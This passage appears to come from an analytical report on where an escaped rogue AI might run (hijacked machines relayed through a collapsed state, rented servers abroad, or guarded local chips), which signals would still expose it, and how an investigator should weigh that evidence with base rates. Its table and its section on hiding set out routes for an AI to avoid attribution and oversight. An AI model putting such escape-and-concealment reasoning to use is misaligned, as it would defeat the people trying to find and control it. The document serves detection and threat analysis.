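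The system might instead run on hijacked machines in many countries and pass its commands through a hijacked router in the collapsed state. The chain of copies that Air and colleagues released crossed four countries in under three hours. The collapse makes little difference in this case, except that nobody can ask the router's owner who connected to it. The other machines' owners may notice large transfers or heavy use of their graphics processors, and local police can examine the disks, but each machine leads to a victim. The bigger danger is that the engineer blames the country where the router is. If foreign carriers cut that country off, its whole population would lose its connection, and the system would need a new relay.

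The third possibility is that the chips are inside the country, perhaps in two servers in a militia-guarded compound. If the system uses a satellite link, the satellite operator knows the building's position. Outsiders would have more trouble finding it than they had finding the scam compounds, which the Associated Press traced with commercial advertising data that recorded the coordinates and internet addresses of devices such as phones. A server room contains few phones, and the data missed much of the equipment even in the scam compounds. A chip that answered a location check could be located to within some hundreds of kilometres, but the militia could keep it disconnected from any network that carries the check.

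Nobody has publicly reported a rogue AI using any of these arrangements. In the table, "finding" means somebody has tested or observed the method, and "inference" means its use here is a judgement based on other cases.

| Where it runs | What still gives a signal | Who receives it | Level of attribution | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rented servers abroad | Customer checks and payments | Cloud company, payment firms | Third (the account), plus a name that may be false | Inference |
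| Rented servers abroad | Weights on the server | Cloud company, police with a court order | Second (the model), and the fourth if its developer answers for it | Inference |
| Hijacked machines | Large transfers, busy graphics processors | Owners, hosting companies | Third (a running copy) | Finding that a model can spread this way, inference that anyone would notice |
| Chips in the country | Position and traffic of a satellite terminal | Satellite operator | None alone, only a building | Finding for scam compounds, inference for an AI |
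| Chips in the country | Reply to a location check | Chip maker or government | None alone, only a rough area | Inference |
| Any of these, if it also calls a provider's model | Canaries in the provider's logs | AI provider | Third (an account, possibly stolen) | Finding in tests, inference for an escaped system |
| Any of these | Commands, writing and timing | Victims | First, sometimes second | Finding in tests, inference for an escaped system |
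| Any of these | Agent identifiers, watermarks, signed content | Nobody, unless the system chooses to use them | None | Inference |

### Whether it would be a good place to hide

Criminals choose such places because nobody with the power to stop them is watching. The Stimson Center writes that scam networks set up where the state is weak or where they can win over the local elite. They can buy protection there, and the people who sell it have no reason to ask what their tenants are doing. Those protectors might accept a rogue AI that could pay rent as readily as any other tenant. The many other criminals nearby would also help hide it, because an investigator who finds an unexplained building with a satellite dish near Myawaddy will assume that it contains scammers.

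A large computing operation would hardly stand out in an ordinary data centre in Virginia, but it would be conspicuous where most buildings barely have power. A thousand eight-chip servers would draw about 13 megawatts with cooling. On generators, they would burn about 94,000 litres of diesel a day, roughly three road tankers' worth. The exhaust heat would show up in infrared satellite images, and the fuel convoys would attract armed groups along the road.

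The scam compounds were conspicuous too. Journalists could film the dishes from the Thai side of the border, yet the compounds kept growing until foreign governments and companies acted, and many of the compounds then moved. A large AI operation would probably attract a stronger response if anyone knew what it was, but from above it would look like a factory or a cryptocurrency mine.

A small operation is much harder to spot. One server and a generator would look like a hotel's back-up supply, and a gaming computer on solar power would not stand out. But for a system that mainly needs computing power, rented or hijacked machines abroad are faster, more reliable and easier to replace. It would therefore most likely use a collapsed state for fronts and relays, and keep at most a few chips there in case its other copies are shut down.

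### The observer's odds

The engineer doesn't know that the culprit is a rogue AI. Suppose that, before looking closely, she thinks one such campaign in 1,000 is. She then finds evidence that is ten times as likely from a rogue AI as from people (a likelihood ratio of 10), so the odds become

1/999 × 10 = 10/999, or a probability of about 1%

Out of 100 campaigns with the same evidence, about 99 would be the work of people. The starting figure is a guess, because no confirmed cases exist to base it on. If the true figure were one in 100,000, the same evidence would raise the probability to only 0.01%.

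| Likelihood ratio | Probability of a rogue AI, starting from 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.12% |
| 10 | 1% |
| 100 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 50% |
| 20,000 | 95% |

A missing identifier is strong evidence that an agent is illegitimate only where nearly all legitimate agents carry one. If 99% do, a missing identifier multiplies the odds that the agent is illegitimate by up to 100. If identifiers had to name a legally recognised person and the agents' owners were typical Somalis, at most 15% of legitimate agents could carry one, and a missing identifier would multiply the odds by at most 1 / 0.85, or about 1.2. People who run agents are probably more likely than other Somalis to have identity papers, so the real limit may be somewhat higher, but it would still be far below 100.

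The engineer might try to make up for weak signals by combining several. Suppose the campaign uses no identifier, pays in cryptocurrency and connects by satellite, and that each of these is true of one in ten human-run campaigns worldwide. If a rogue AI would always do all three, each signal has a ratio of 10. Multiplying the three ratios gives 1,000, which appears to raise the probability to 50%.

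Treating the three signals as independent would be a serious mistake, because they have a common cause. People in a collapsed state lack identifiers because there is no register, pay in cryptocurrency because they lack bank accounts, and use satellites because the phone network is down. If each of these traits appears in 10% of human campaigns, and nine in ten of the campaigns with one trait have all three, then 9% of all human campaigns have all three. The combined ratio is 1 / 0.09, or about 11, and the probability is 1.1%. The second and third signals add almost nothing, since one signal alone gives a ratio of 10.

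It helps to compare the campaign with others from the same country rather than with campaigns worldwide. If nearly everyone there uses cryptocurrency and satellite links, those traits don't help identify the intruder, and the engineer can look for things that local gangs rarely do. One example is a close match between the intruder's writing and a lost model's, especially if the developer's complete logs show that no customer produced the text. That match has little to do with how people in the country pay or connect, so she could reasonably multiply its likelihood ratio by that of, for example, a 119-gigabyte transfer to a newly hijacked machine. Even then, a criminal who had stolen the same weights would leave both traces.

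Her best response at 1% depends on what happens if she is wrong. Asking a cloud company to keep its logs for longer than 30 days does little harm, and she may be able to settle the question from them. Asking a satellite operator to disconnect the district could leave a village without warning of the next air strike, with a 99% chance that there was no rogue AI to stop.
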